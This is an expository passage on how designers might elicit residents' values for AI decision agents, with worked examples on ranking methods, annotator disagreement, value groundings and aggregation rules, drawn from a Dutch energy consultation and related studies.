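Designers may be able to use disagreement between annotators without resolving it. Homayounirad and colleagues trained programs to predict whether annotators would disagree about a value in an argument. They used the original labels for eight values from the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. A program trained directly on whether the annotators had disagreed reached an F1-score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing them scored 0.36 at best.

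In a consultation, such a program could flag comments that need more annotators or a follow-up question to the writer. A town would need it most for the values that annotators disagreed about most, but the best version did worst on those values.

#### Differences between groups

If readers' perspectives differ, the differences might follow culture, language or social group. In *Cultural influences on the measurement of personal values through words*, Wilson, Mihalcea and colleagues (2016) warn that a model built in one culture may have unforeseen consequences in another. There is little evidence so far that group membership predicts how someone labels a text. Homayounirad and colleagues report that earlier attempts to use annotators' demographic data had mixed results.

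The narrow samples make it hard to conclude more. Epstein and colleagues recruited only Americans, and the annotators whose labels Homayounirad and colleagues used all had a Western background. For now, a council can't assume that one annotator from each age group or neighbourhood would represent how that group interprets text.

#### What counts as the correct label

The two views lead to different tests of a detector. If disagreement is error, the detector should predict the consensus. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) applied this test to 4,503 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues had collected. A language model had a root-mean-square error of 1.45 points from the average rating, compared with 1.74 for individual people. The model therefore predicted the average rating better than a single annotator did, even though the standard GPT model that Epstein and colleagues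 tested agreed poorly with individuals.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose half the raters give a post 0 for humility and half give it 4. A program that outputs 2 matches the average exactly but differs from every rater's score by 2. Such a program would suit a council that wants to know how the public as a whole reads a set of comments. The council would need the separate ratings to find out whether some residents see a threat in a text that others find harmless.

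*Value Portrait* (2025) links a text to a value if the people who say the text resembles their own thinking also tend to score high on that value in a questionnaire. This avoids relying on the judgement of annotators, who may have stereotyped ideas of how a value sounds, but any errors in the questionnaire carry over into the labels.

To learn what residents value, the council needs to know what the writer of a comment meant. Annotators' labels can't guarantee that, whether they are combined by majority vote or kept as separate ratings. If two annotators read "Leave the hills as they are" as landscape preservation and a third reads it as tradition, the majority label is landscape preservation. But if the writer's family has farmed those hills for generations, the third annotator was right, and the council could find that out by asking the writer.

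## Estimating each person's priorities from choices and reasons

People who comment in a consultation have usually also made a choice, such as how to divide points among policy options. A designer can use both the comment and the choice as evidence of how each person ranks the values on the list.

A choice alone rarely reveals how a person ranks their values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who has installed solar panels, whose motive may have been sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither. A council planning subsidies needs to know which, because a household that wanted lower bills may lose interest when electricity gets cheaper, while one that wanted to cut emissions may not.

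The person's stated reason can answer this question, but it can also conflict with the choice. Suppose most supporters of a subsidy mention sustainability, and a new participant supports it but writes only about saving money. The software that detects values may have misread the comment. Or the participant may associate the subsidy with different values than other people do, or may not act on their stated values. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) proposed ways to handle such conflicts in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, and the 2024 paper revised and extended them.

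### Should reasons count for more than choices?

Both papers start from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something tend to treat considerations about it as reasons when they decide what to do. Siebert and colleagues give the example of Alice. If she values online privacy, she should bring it up when she and her friends discuss careless sharing on social media. She probably does not value it if she never considers it relevant to any decision. The researchers infer that if people choose by weighing their values, those values should appear in the reasons they give. Their methods therefore rely on the reason when it points to a different value than the choice does.

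This inference goes further than Scheffler's account. Kumar (2018) reports in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value* that, for Scheffler, valuing something also involves believing it is worth valuing, being open to certain emotions about it and seeing those emotions as appropriate. Only the disposition to treat it as a source of reasons concerns deliberation. People can also consider something without writing it down. A resident might think about cost, the landscape and who should be in charge, then write one line about the landscape.

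A person's reason also doesn't show how much a value mattered to them. Alice may share a photo of her conference talk because social recognition matters more to her on that occasion, even though she still values privacy.

A more serious objection is that people may invent their reasons afterwards. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* by asking 160 passers-by in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. They then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements, and asked the participants to read out and explain their answers. They found that 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Even when the original answer was at the end of the scale, 31% of the reversals went unnoticed.

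The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason that played no part in their choice, but not that they usually do, because it tricked them into explaining an answer they had not given. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a later study of this effect, presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people notice some swaps without reporting them.

Other experiments suggest that people often know why they chose as they did. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. Within each person, the reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained the choices, at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of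 films. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices and tried to infer the weights were less accurate than the participant.

These participants rated a list of attributes that they had just seen 100 times, which is easier than explaining a policy choice in one's own words. The results support asking people about their reasons, preferably with a list of values in front of them. They are much weaker evidence that a value missing from a short comment did not matter to the writer.

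### From points to a ranking

Both papers use data from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân. Of the 1,376 residents who divided their points there, 876 wrote at least one motivation, and together they wrote 3,229. The priorities of the other 500 can be estimated only from how they divided their points.

Four annotators found 18 values in the motivations. Liscio and colleagues used only the values with at least 250 labels, except necessity, which they did not consider a well-formulated value. The remaining five account for only 47% of the labels. A resident who wrote only about sharing burdens fairly or keeping the area liveable would therefore appear to have mentioned no value.

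The researchers next recorded which values are relevant to which options in a value-option matrix, called VO. A 1 in the matrix means that at least 20 motivations for an option mentioned the value. Everyone starts with the same matrix.

| Value | 1. Municipality takes the lead | 2. Residents do it themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. Large-scale generation in a few places | 5. Energy storage | 6. Major national supplier |
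|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest method, C, uses only the choices. A value's score is the sum of the points that a person gave to the options marked 1 in its row. If C also stands for the person's list of points and U for the list of scores, then

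U = VO × C

Suppose a resident gives the six options 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points. Leadership gets 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, and cooperation gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. Method C ranks cost-effectiveness first (100), followed by cooperation (80), nature and landscape (70), leadership (60) and self-determination (30).

Much of this ranking depends on the matrix rather than on the resident. Cost-effectiveness has a 1 for every option, so it ranks first or joint first for everybody. Cooperation has a 1 wherever leadership does, so leadership can never rank above cooperation, however a resident divides the points. For the same reason, self-determination can never rank above nature and landscape.

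The first two options have a 1 for all five values, so points given to them raise every score equally and don't change the order of the values. Yet these options received more than half of all points. A resident who gave all 100 points to "Inhabitants do it themselves" would have all five values tied, even though self-determination is the obvious motive.

The binary matrix also doesn't show how strongly a value is linked to an option. Motivations for letting the municipality take the lead had 604 labels for these five values, 349 for leadership and 35 for self-determination, but both values have a 1 in the matrix. Using each value's share of the labels instead would give leadership 0.58 and self-determination 0.06. Self-determination would then be the top value for the resident who wanted people to do it themselves. Liscio and colleagues also recommend trying alternatives to the binary matrix,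 such as one that compares every pair of values.

A better matrix would still spread the credit for a choice over several values, but some people decide on a single consideration. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants combined all the attributes in a weighted sum. The others used simpler rules, such as choosing by one attribute. If residents also use such rules, method C gives credit to values they ignored.

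### Four ways to use the reasons

The other four methods use the values that annotators or software found in a person's motivations.

- *Method M* ignores the points and ranks values by how often the person's motivations mention them.
- *Method TB*, for tie-breaker, starts with the ranking from method C. If two values are tied and the motivations mention only one of them, that value moves ahead. For example, 30, 40, 10 and 20 points for the first four options give leadership and cooperation 80 points each. If the resident mentions cooperation but not leadership, cooperation goes first.
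- *Method MC* treats motivations as more relevant than choices. If a person justifies an option with a value that ranks below others, the method assumes that the unmentioned, higher-ranked values were irrelevant to that option for this person. It changes their entries for the option from 1 to 0 and calculates the scores again.
- *Method MO* compares the motivations for different options. If a person justifies one option by leadership and another by self-determination, it removes self-determination from the first option and leadership from the second.

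The resident from the earlier example gave 30 points to option 3, letting the market decide. Suppose the resident's only written reason is that energy companies should take charge, which annotators label as leadership. Method C had ranked cost-effectiveness, cooperation, and nature and landscape above leadership, so Method MC removes these three values from option 3. Cost-effectiveness falls from 100 to 70 and cooperation from 80 to 50. Nature and landscape stays at 70 because it already had a 0 for this option. The new scores are 70, 70, 60, 50 and 30.

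| Method | Ranking for this resident |
|---|---|
| C | Cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature and landscape, leadership, self-determination |
| M | Leadership, then the other four tied |
| TB | Same as C, because C produced no ties |
| MC | Cost-effectiveness tied with nature and landscape, then leadership, cooperation, self-determination |
| MO | Same as C, because the resident gave only one reason |

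Leadership is the only value this resident mentioned, but method MC still ranks it third, behind nature and landscape. A motivation affects only the points given to the option it justifies, and this resident gave no reason for 70 of their points.

Method MC only changes ones to zeros, so a value can also score zero even when a person mentions it. Suppose another resident gives all 100 points to storage and gives cooperation as the reason, but cooperation has a 0 for storage. The method removes storage's links to three other values but does not add a link to cooperation, so all five values score zero. Applying method TB afterwards moves cooperation ahead of the other four.

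A developer using method MC should follow the written description rather than the pseudocode. In the description, a value loses its points only if the person did not mention it, but the pseudocode in both papers leaves out this check. If a resident justified the market option by both cost-effectiveness and leadership, the pseudocode would remove the points for cost-effectiveness simply because it ranked higher than leadership.

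A more serious flaw of method MO is that it can lower the scores only of values the person mentioned. Suppose the first resident had instead justified option 1 with leadership and option 2 with self-determination. Leadership would fall from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, but cost-effectiveness, which the resident never mentioned, would stay at 100.

The researchers also combined three of the methods, applying MO, then MC, then TB. On average, this reduced the number of ones in the matrix from 21 to about 16. Liscio and colleagues warn that repeated use over several consultations could leave too few ones to work with.

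### How well the methods matched human judgement

Two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' points and motivations. For up to four pairs of values per participant, they judged which value the participant ranked higher, whether the two were equal, or whether there was too little information to tell. The researchers drew the pairs from those on which the methods disagreed.

The evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in 281, or 27%. In the rest, they had 269 comparisons in common and agreed on 122, or 45%. Their kappa was 0.247, which implies they would have agreed on about 27% by chance.

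In Liscio and colleagues' main test, the combined method matched the 122 agreed judgements 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Method M did nearly as well as the combined method, and method MC also beat method C. Method MO did slightly worse than method C, perhaps because it penalises the values people mention.

The figure of 2.64 is less impressive than it seems because the baseline, which used choices alone, was weak. No method can match more than 100% of the judgements, so the baseline matched at most 38%, while picking at random from the three possible answers would match about 33%. The baseline also could never rank anything above cost-effectiveness. A fairer test would compare the combined method with a version of method C that used the graded matrix.

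The test also favours methods that rely on motivations, because the evaluators read the same motivations and probably agreed most often when a motivation clearly named one of the two values. Nobody asked the participants how they ranked the values, so the results show that the combined method can reproduce some of an outside reader's judgements, but not that those judgements were right. The observers in the study by Morris and colleagues had also seen all the relevant choices, but they were less accurate than the people who made those choices.

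The researchers also chose the combination's order after comparing it with the alternative, MC before MO, on the evaluators' answers. This may have made the combination look slightly better than it would on new data. Since its lead over motivations alone was small, the test provides little evidence that the points improved the estimates.

The choice of method would still matter to a council. Averaged over the participants, leadership ranked first when estimated from motivations alone, last from choices alone, and fourth from the combined method, though the fourth-place result did not differ significantly from those ranked next to it. The motivations-only method (M) and the combined method matched the evaluators about equally well, so the council could not use the test to determine whether residents want someone to take charge of energy policy more than they want low costs.

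The results also changed between the two papers. Siebert and colleagues had reported that the combination matched the evaluators 3.31 times as often as choices alone, using the same number of comparisons. Their matrix linked cooperation to large-scale generation based on only 17 motivations, below their own minimum of 20. The 2024 matrix has a 0 there. This correction may explain the lower figure, although the two papers also differ in how they justify the order of the methods. The combined method ranked self-determination last on average in the earlier paper and third in the later one.

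Other researchers already use these rankings. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) starts from them to group residents around several shared value systems, so that different areas of the municipality could have different policies. Mistakes in the rankings would carry over into those groups.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent could resolve some conflicts by asking people what they meant, but a council cannot question everyone at length. Liscio and colleagues therefore designed a disambiguation strategy that selects for questioning the participants whose points and motivations conflict most. Their answers also provide new examples for training the program that labels motivations with values.

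1. A language model learns to detect the five values from a small set of labelled motivations.
2. It labels the motivations of everyone else.
3. For each of these people, the software produces one ranking from their points and another from the labels, using methods C and M.
4. It selects the people whose two rankings differ most.
5. An agent asks these people whether it has interpreted their motivations correctly.
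6. The model learns from the corrected labels, and the process starts again from step 2.

Active learning means choosing the most useful examples for people to label. Most strategies select texts that are difficult for the model, but this one selects people whose rankings may be wrong, because the council needs the rankings.

#### Measuring the conflict

The strategy measures the difference between two rankings by their Kemeny distance, which compares them on every pair of values. For values j and k, let x be 1 if the first ranking puts j ahead, −1 if it puts k ahead and 0 if they are tied. Let y be the same for the second ranking. The distance is

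d = ½ × the sum of |x − y| over all ordered pairs j and k

The formula halves the sum because the sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. A pair adds 0 to the distance if the rankings agree on it, 1 if only one ranking ties the two values, and 2 if the rankings put them in opposite orders. Five values make ten pairs, so the distance ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 20 for exact opposites.

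One problem with using this distance is that part of it can come from values a resident did not mention, as with the resident who mentioned only leadership. Method C ranks three values above leadership and method M ranks them below it, which adds 6. Both methods rank leadership above self-determination, which adds nothing. The other six pairs are tied in method M because the resident did not mention those values. Each tie adds 1, so the ties account for 6 of the total distance of 12.

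Someone whose motivations mention none of the five values has a distance of 10 if their points produce no ties. That is more than the average of 8.0 that Liscio and colleagues report for this consultation, although the person has said nothing that conflicts with their choices. The strategy did tend to select people who had written fewer motivations than average.

#### Why it did no better than random selection

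Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy in a simulation. They trained RobBERT, a Dutch version of RoBERTa, on the motivations of 10% of the available participants. In each round, the strategy selected 39 more people, about 5% of those available. The researchers used the original annotators' labels for these people's motivations rather than asking the people what they had meant. They ran the experiment ten times, setting aside a different tenth of the data for testing each time.

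They compared the strategy with selecting people at random and with uncertainty sampling, which selects the motivations whose labels the model is least sure about. All three improved the model at about the same rate. After training on roughly 30% of the motivations, the model came close to the micro-averaged F1-score of 0.64 it reached with all the training data. The three strategies also improved the estimated rankings at a similar rate. With about 15% of the data, uncertainty sampling produced slightly worse rankings than the other two, but Liscio and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

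Their first explanation is that the accuracy of the rankings depends most on the accuracy of the labels, and all three ways of selecting examples taught the model about equally well in this small dataset. Their second is that the distance between the two rankings may be a poor guide to whom to ask, because it was already large for most participants. The effect of ties supports this. A simple change would be to count only pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The resident who mentioned leadership would then score 6, and a person who mentioned no values would score 0.

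The researchers judged the rankings by how close they were to those from a model trained on all the data, so a strategy could score worse for avoiding one of that model's mistakes. The full model's rankings had an average Kemeny distance of 1.88 from rankings based on the annotators' labels, which is less than the distance created by reversing one pair. The model had been trained on the same motivations it was labelling, which may explain why the distance was so small for a detector with an F1-score of 0.64. The distance would probably be larger for new comments.

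Liscio and colleagues note another risk in selecting the people with the largest conflicts. These people may be unusual, or their comments may be garbled, so a model that learns mainly from them may not suit everyone else. They suggest also trying people whose division of points is furthest from the average, or people with the most ties in their estimated ranking. A council could use ties to find people who have given too little evidence and ask them for more, and count only reversed pairs to find real conflicts.

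The simulation could not test the main benefit of asking people, because the original annotators supplied all the answers. A real resident might have said that the annotators had misunderstood a comment, or might have reconsidered the choice. Selecting the right people to ask could therefore be useful even if it did not improve the model's F1-score.

### Letting people check the result

Siebert and colleagues' diagram of the planned system shows an agent asking a user, "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" The 2024 paper proposes letting participants correct the labels on their motivations, change their points, add reasons or adjust the estimated ranking directly. A council should record which of these a person does, because a corrected label shows that the detector made a mistake, while a changed division of points means the person has reconsidered.

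In their 2023 framework for value inference, Liscio and colleagues add that people need an explicit way to dispute the results, but that some may deliberately mislead their agents. For instance, a resident who opposes turbines near home could exaggerate how much the landscape matters to them. A correction is therefore new evidence about a person's priorities, but it may not be accurate.

Yun and colleagues showed people their estimated values in two-hour interviews with the 20 participants who had chatted with an AI companion. The participants could see which topics the model had found in their chats and trace them back to the evidence. They liked seeing themselves from the outside and discovering new connections. They objected when the model inferred too much from what they happened to have said, missed cultural nuances or reduced them to a type.

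By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on an AI system's explanations. A resident may accept an estimated ranking because the explanation sounds plausible, so a high acceptance rate would be weak evidence that the method works.

Methods M and MC both rank a value lower when a person doesn't mention it. An agent could avoid this mistake by asking about the unmentioned values. Someone who wrote only about leadership might say that the landscape matters just as much but seemed too obvious to mention.

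The agent's questions can influence the reasons people give. When Rahman and colleagues had people discuss a dilemma with a language model before writing advice, the advice contained words and ideas from their own conversations. If an agent talks about the landscape before the resident writes a motivation, the value detector may find a concern that the agent introduced.

A council could reduce this problem by collecting the points and motivations before the agent mentions values. It could then ask each resident to compare a few pairs of values, and only afterwards show them the estimated ranking with the points and comments behind it. The council could test the method against these comparisons, and any later changes of mind would show how much the estimate had influenced people. The most useful pairs are those the methods rank differently. For the resident in the worked example, method M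 ranks leadership above nature and landscape, while method MC ranks it below, so a single question would show which method was right about that pair.

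## Using elicited values in an agent and tracing the errors that come with them

Even with a list of the town's values and an estimated ranking for every resident, an agent still can't choose between turbines and rooftop panels. Someone has to give it a grounding, which is a rule for how well each option serves each value, and also turn the rankings into weights and combine the weights of residents who disagree. Any of these steps can change the recommendation, even if the list and the rankings are right.

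### From a ranking to a decision

In the earlier example, the turbines scored 0.9 for energy independence and 0.2 for landscape, and the panels scored 0.5 and 0.8. If a resident gives independence a weight of w and landscape the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

turbines = 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w

panels = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

The totals are equal when w is 0.6. Residents with weights of 0.55 and 0.70 both rank independence first, but the panels are better for the resident at 0.55 and the turbines for the resident at 0.70. An agent given only the ranking can't tell these two residents apart.

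Weights also depend on the units of the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the agent takes the highway. If the designer had recorded travel time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double and the weighted totals would be −9.2 and −9.6. The agent would then drive through the city, although the driver's priorities had not changed.

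A survey that asks whether independence matters twice as much as landscape has the same problem, because it doesn't specify how much of each is being compared. A Participatory Value Evaluation is better in this respect because participants see the estimated effects of each option.

The agent also needs scores for doing nothing. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, define each value by two functions, one that scores performing an action in a given context and one that scores not performing it, both on a scale from −1 to 1. At a road accident, for instance, helping gets a positive score for benevolence and failing to help gets a negative one. In the energy case, letting the current power contract run out needs a score for affordability.

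### Learning groundings and group priorities

Writing a grounding by hand is difficult when a value has several aspects. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning it from comparisons. For each pair of options, the method takes as input which one serves a particular value better and which one a person prefers overall. It learns the grounding from the first kind of comparison and the weights from the second. The method assumes that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value, but that groups weigh the values differently.

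The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects scores with answers. If options x and y have scores A(x) and A(y), the probability that a person judges x better is

P = e^A(x) ÷ (e^A(x) + e^A(y))

Equal scores give 0.50, and scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.67. The program then works as follows.

1. It starts with a random grounding and random weights for each group.
2. It puts each person in the group whose weights best reproduce that person's choices.
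3. It adjusts the grounding and the weights to fit the answers better, giving priority to the answers about particular values.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, sometimes adding or removing a group so that it doesn't settle too early on a poor solution.

The test data came from 388 rail travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two routes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort guided these choices, and defined these values themselves instead of asking the travellers. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In 28% of comparisons, these two features did not both favour the same route, so the program could rank either route as more comfortable.

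The program reproduced 80.7% of the choices with one set of weights for everybody and 84.5% with three groups. Almost all the weight in the single set was on comfort. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Largest weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

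The program had no data on why people were travelling, yet business travellers made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample. This suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost group, compared with 8% of the whole sample, but that 16% is only about six people.

The program also reproduced every answer about particular values. Because those answers came from the researchers' own definitions, this shows that a network can learn a rule for comfort, but not that the travellers would accept the rule.

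A model that ignored values fitted the choices much better, reproducing 96.4% of them with a single function for all travellers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of a few simple values can't fully explain what people prefer. The gap between the models may be smaller than it looks, because a network of this design has more than 2,500 adjustable parameters and could have memorised many of the 3,492 choices.

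The large weight on comfort is also suspect. The researchers think the program may have used its freedom in the 28% of unclear cases to fit choices that the other definitions could not explain. If so, an agent that told a traveller "I chose this route for your comfort" might be giving the wrong reason.

### From preferences to behaviour

Choosing a train is a single decision, but many agents take a series of actions that change what they can do next. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such cases. The new version uses comparisons between whole sequences of actions and learns a policy (a rule for what to do in each state) for each group. It also collects more comparisons during learning, using sequences that the agent's current policies produce.

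They tested it on simulated people in two settings. In the first, firefighters in a burning building weigh professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives no matter what. In the second, a car tries to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps. The first setting had 15 people with five value systems among them, and the second had 28 people with 14.

The table compares three methods. The loss is the largest shortfall in how well the groups' policies served any set of weights, compared with reference policies trained with the true grounding. Losses in the two settings are on different scales.

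| Method | Preferences reproduced, firefighters | Loss, firefighters | Preferences reproduced, car | Loss, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 46.65 | 77.1% | 18.56 |
| Earlier method with continued questions | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

In the firefighter results, the method that learned from a fixed set of comparisons reproduced 91.5% of preferences it had not seen, almost as many as the earlier method with continued questioning, but its policies were useless. An agent looks for the actions with the highest scores, so it tends to find the ones that a faulty grounding overrates, and a few mistakes about those actions can do great damage. A designer who checked only how well the model predicted residents' preferences would miss this problem.

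The new method usually found four groups in the firefighter setting, where there were five value systems, and between four and six in the car setting, where there were 14. Only 47.1% of its group policies for the firefighters were among the best possible, although the others were close.

It also needs a lot of answers. Each simulated firefighter supplied 100 comparisons for each of the two values and 100 overall preferences before the further questions began. Few residents would answer 300 questions about energy policy, and real people would be less consistent than simulated ones.

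An agent can also behave well with the wrong weights. In their study of individual agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai's roads. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The program learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, yet its routes matched the driver's perfectly. Driving on the faster roads on this map also used less fuel, so the program could not separate efficiency from sustainability using the driver's choices.

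These weights would work until the two values conflicted, for example if electric cars made slow roads more economical than fast ones. The town could have the same problem if every option in the consultation that increased independence also lowered bills. The agent could not then predict whether residents would want an expensive battery that increased independence. The designer could prevent this by including some options in which the two values conflict.

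### Combining people's weights

Roger Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to combine value systems by finding the one with the smallest overall distance from everybody's. For a single value with individual weights w₁ to wₙ, the method looks for the shared weight c that minimises

(|w₁ − c|^p + … + |wₙ − c|^p)^(1/p)

Choosing p means choosing an ethical principle. According to *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, p = 1 is utilitarian and p = ∞ is egalitarian. With p = 1, the method minimises the sum of the distances, so c is the median. As p grows, the largest distance counts for more. At p = ∞ only the largest distance matters, so c is the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights.

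Suppose five residents weight energy independence at 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. In the second row of the table, the 0.8 has become 0, perhaps because the software recorded a blank answer as zero.

| Reported weights | p = 1 (median) | p = 2 (mean) | p = ∞ (midpoint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The agent recommends turbines at a combined weight of 0.70. After the false report, turbines and panels tie under the median, and panels are clearly ahead under the midpoint. Liscio and colleagues warn in their 2023 framework that one misreport can significantly change an egalitarian result.

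The egalitarian rule also rewards exaggeration. If one of the residents at 0.6 reports 0.4 instead, the midpoint falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the value that resident wants, while the median stays at 0.70.

But the median can leave a minority with no influence. If three residents in the town centre have weights of 0.9 and two in the village under the ridge have weights of 0.1, the median is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if the villagers' weights were 0.8. The midpoint between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which is far from everyone. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake for each person. A distance of 0.2 counts the same for a villager who would live beside the turbines as for someone who would never see them.

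Distances between weights can also be misleading because a larger distance doesn't always mean a different decision. Residents at 0.65 and 0.95 would both choose turbines, while a resident at 0.55 would choose differently from the one at 0.65, even though their weights are closer. Abia and colleagues therefore suggest minimising the distance between the decisions that follow from the individual value systems and those that follow from the combined one.

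They also point out that people may give a value the same weight but mean opposite things by it. Two people can both rank security first, though one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The combined system will also rank security first, but an average of the two meanings may satisfy neither person. Abia and colleagues recommend combining personal interpretations only when they differ slightly. A council should first check how much they differ, for example by asking residents which of two concrete options better serves the value.

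#### Several agreements instead of one

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* describes software that lets people form groups, each with a shared value system. Each person has a tolerance, the greatest distance from others' value systems that they will accept. The software links two people when the distance between their systems is within both tolerances. In each round, a person's system moves towards those of the people they are linked to, but also back towards their original system. Links form or break as distances change, and the people who remain connected make up a group.

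The researchers applied this to the rankings that Siebert and colleagues had estimated for 876 residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a rare case of one team using values that another had elicited. Nobody had asked the residents how far they would compromise, so the researchers calculated four tolerances from the distances between participants and applied each to everyone.

| Tolerance | Groups |
|---|---|
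| First quartile of the distances | 45 |
| Median | 8 |
| Third quartile | 3 |
| Maximum | 1 |

The strictest tolerance produced one large group and many small ones, often of a single person. The researchers preferred the version with eight groups and ranked the six energy policies for each. The policy of becoming a major national supplier of sustainable energy came first in one group and last in another. A council would also need to know the size of each group, since a ranking doesn't show whether it represents 500 residents or two.

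The grouped value systems were closer to people's own than a single shared system was. This was expected, because adding groups nearly always improves the fit, and 876 groups of one would fit perfectly. Deciding what to do with eight rankings is harder. If the groups live in different places, separate policies for each area could work for rooftop panels. But the town has only one ridge, so the council eventually has to choose between the groups.

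### How an error reaches the decision

An error at an early step can look like a finding by the time it reaches the agent. The following numbers are invented. Suppose value A appears in 30% of residents' comments and value B in 40%. The detector finds 90% of the comments that mention A but only 50% of those that mention B. For each value, it also wrongly marks 2% of the comments that don't mention it. The reported share is

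reported share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

For A, this is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.02, or 28.4%. For B, it is 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 21.2%. The detector has reversed the order, so an agent that took its weights from these shares would favour the wrong value.

The council could easily miss this. About 95% of the comments marked for A and 94% of those marked for B are correct, so staff who read only marked comments would find few errors. To notice the problem, they would have to read a random sample that included unmarked comments. Such unequal detection is realistic, given the differences between values in the 2023 and 2024 contests.

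If the council knows the error rates for its own comments, it can correct the shares:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For B, this gives (0.212 − 0.02) ÷ (0.50 − 0.02), or 40%. The correction is sensitive to the recall estimate, though. If the council estimated recall at 0.40 instead of 0.50, it would conclude that 51% of comments mention B.

A real error may have carried over in the same way. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* used the estimates from Siebert and colleagues' 2022 paper, whose matrix mistakenly linked cooperation to large-scale generation. The 2024 version removed that link. If the shared data still contained it, it could have affected which residents were grouped together and how their groups ranked the policies.

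The same paper's second case study, on values in 36 European countries, reports that the more religious group of countries rated both divorce and same-sex parents more favourably than the more permissive group did. This result needs checking because a swapped label or reversed scale could produce it. Measures of how close the countries in each group are to each other would not reveal such an error.

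Errors made in one step do not always grow in the next. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues estimated the simulated firefighters' weights twice, once with the true grounding and once with the grounding their program had learned. The learned grounding contained visible errors, but the weights were never off by more than 0.002. However, the program had learned from thousands of exact numerical comparisons, which no group of residents could provide.

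None of these studies tests the whole chain from elicitation to an agent's behaviour. The rail study starts with values that the researchers chose and ends with predicted choices. The firefighter and car studies include behaviour, but the people and their values are simulated. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* starts with real residents and ends with ranked policies that no agent carries out. In 2023, Liscio and colleagues called for researchers to measure resilience to false reports for each step and for the framework as a whole.

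A council could run a modest version of that test by replacing one step at a time with a more reliable method, such as using human labels for 300 comments instead of the detector's, and checking whether the recommendation changes. It could then show residents two recommendations, one based on their elicited values and one based on equal weights, without saying which was which. If residents did not prefer the one based on their values, the elicitation would have added little, even if each step scored well.

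### People missing from the data and values that change

Even accurate estimates describe only the people who took part. Abia and colleagues report that 137,622 people voted on Paris's participatory budget in 2023, about 6.5% of the city's population, and the process is considered one of the most successful of its kind. Some studies suggest that participants in such budgets are usually wealthier than other residents.

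A common remedy is to give underrepresented groups more weight. If tenants make up 40% of the town but only 10 of 100 participants, each tenant would get a weight of 4 and each homeowner a weight of 2/3. This corrects the proportions, but it assumes that the ten tenants resemble those who stayed away. It also gives each tenant's mistakes four times the weight. Inviting more tenants would be slower but would solve both problems.

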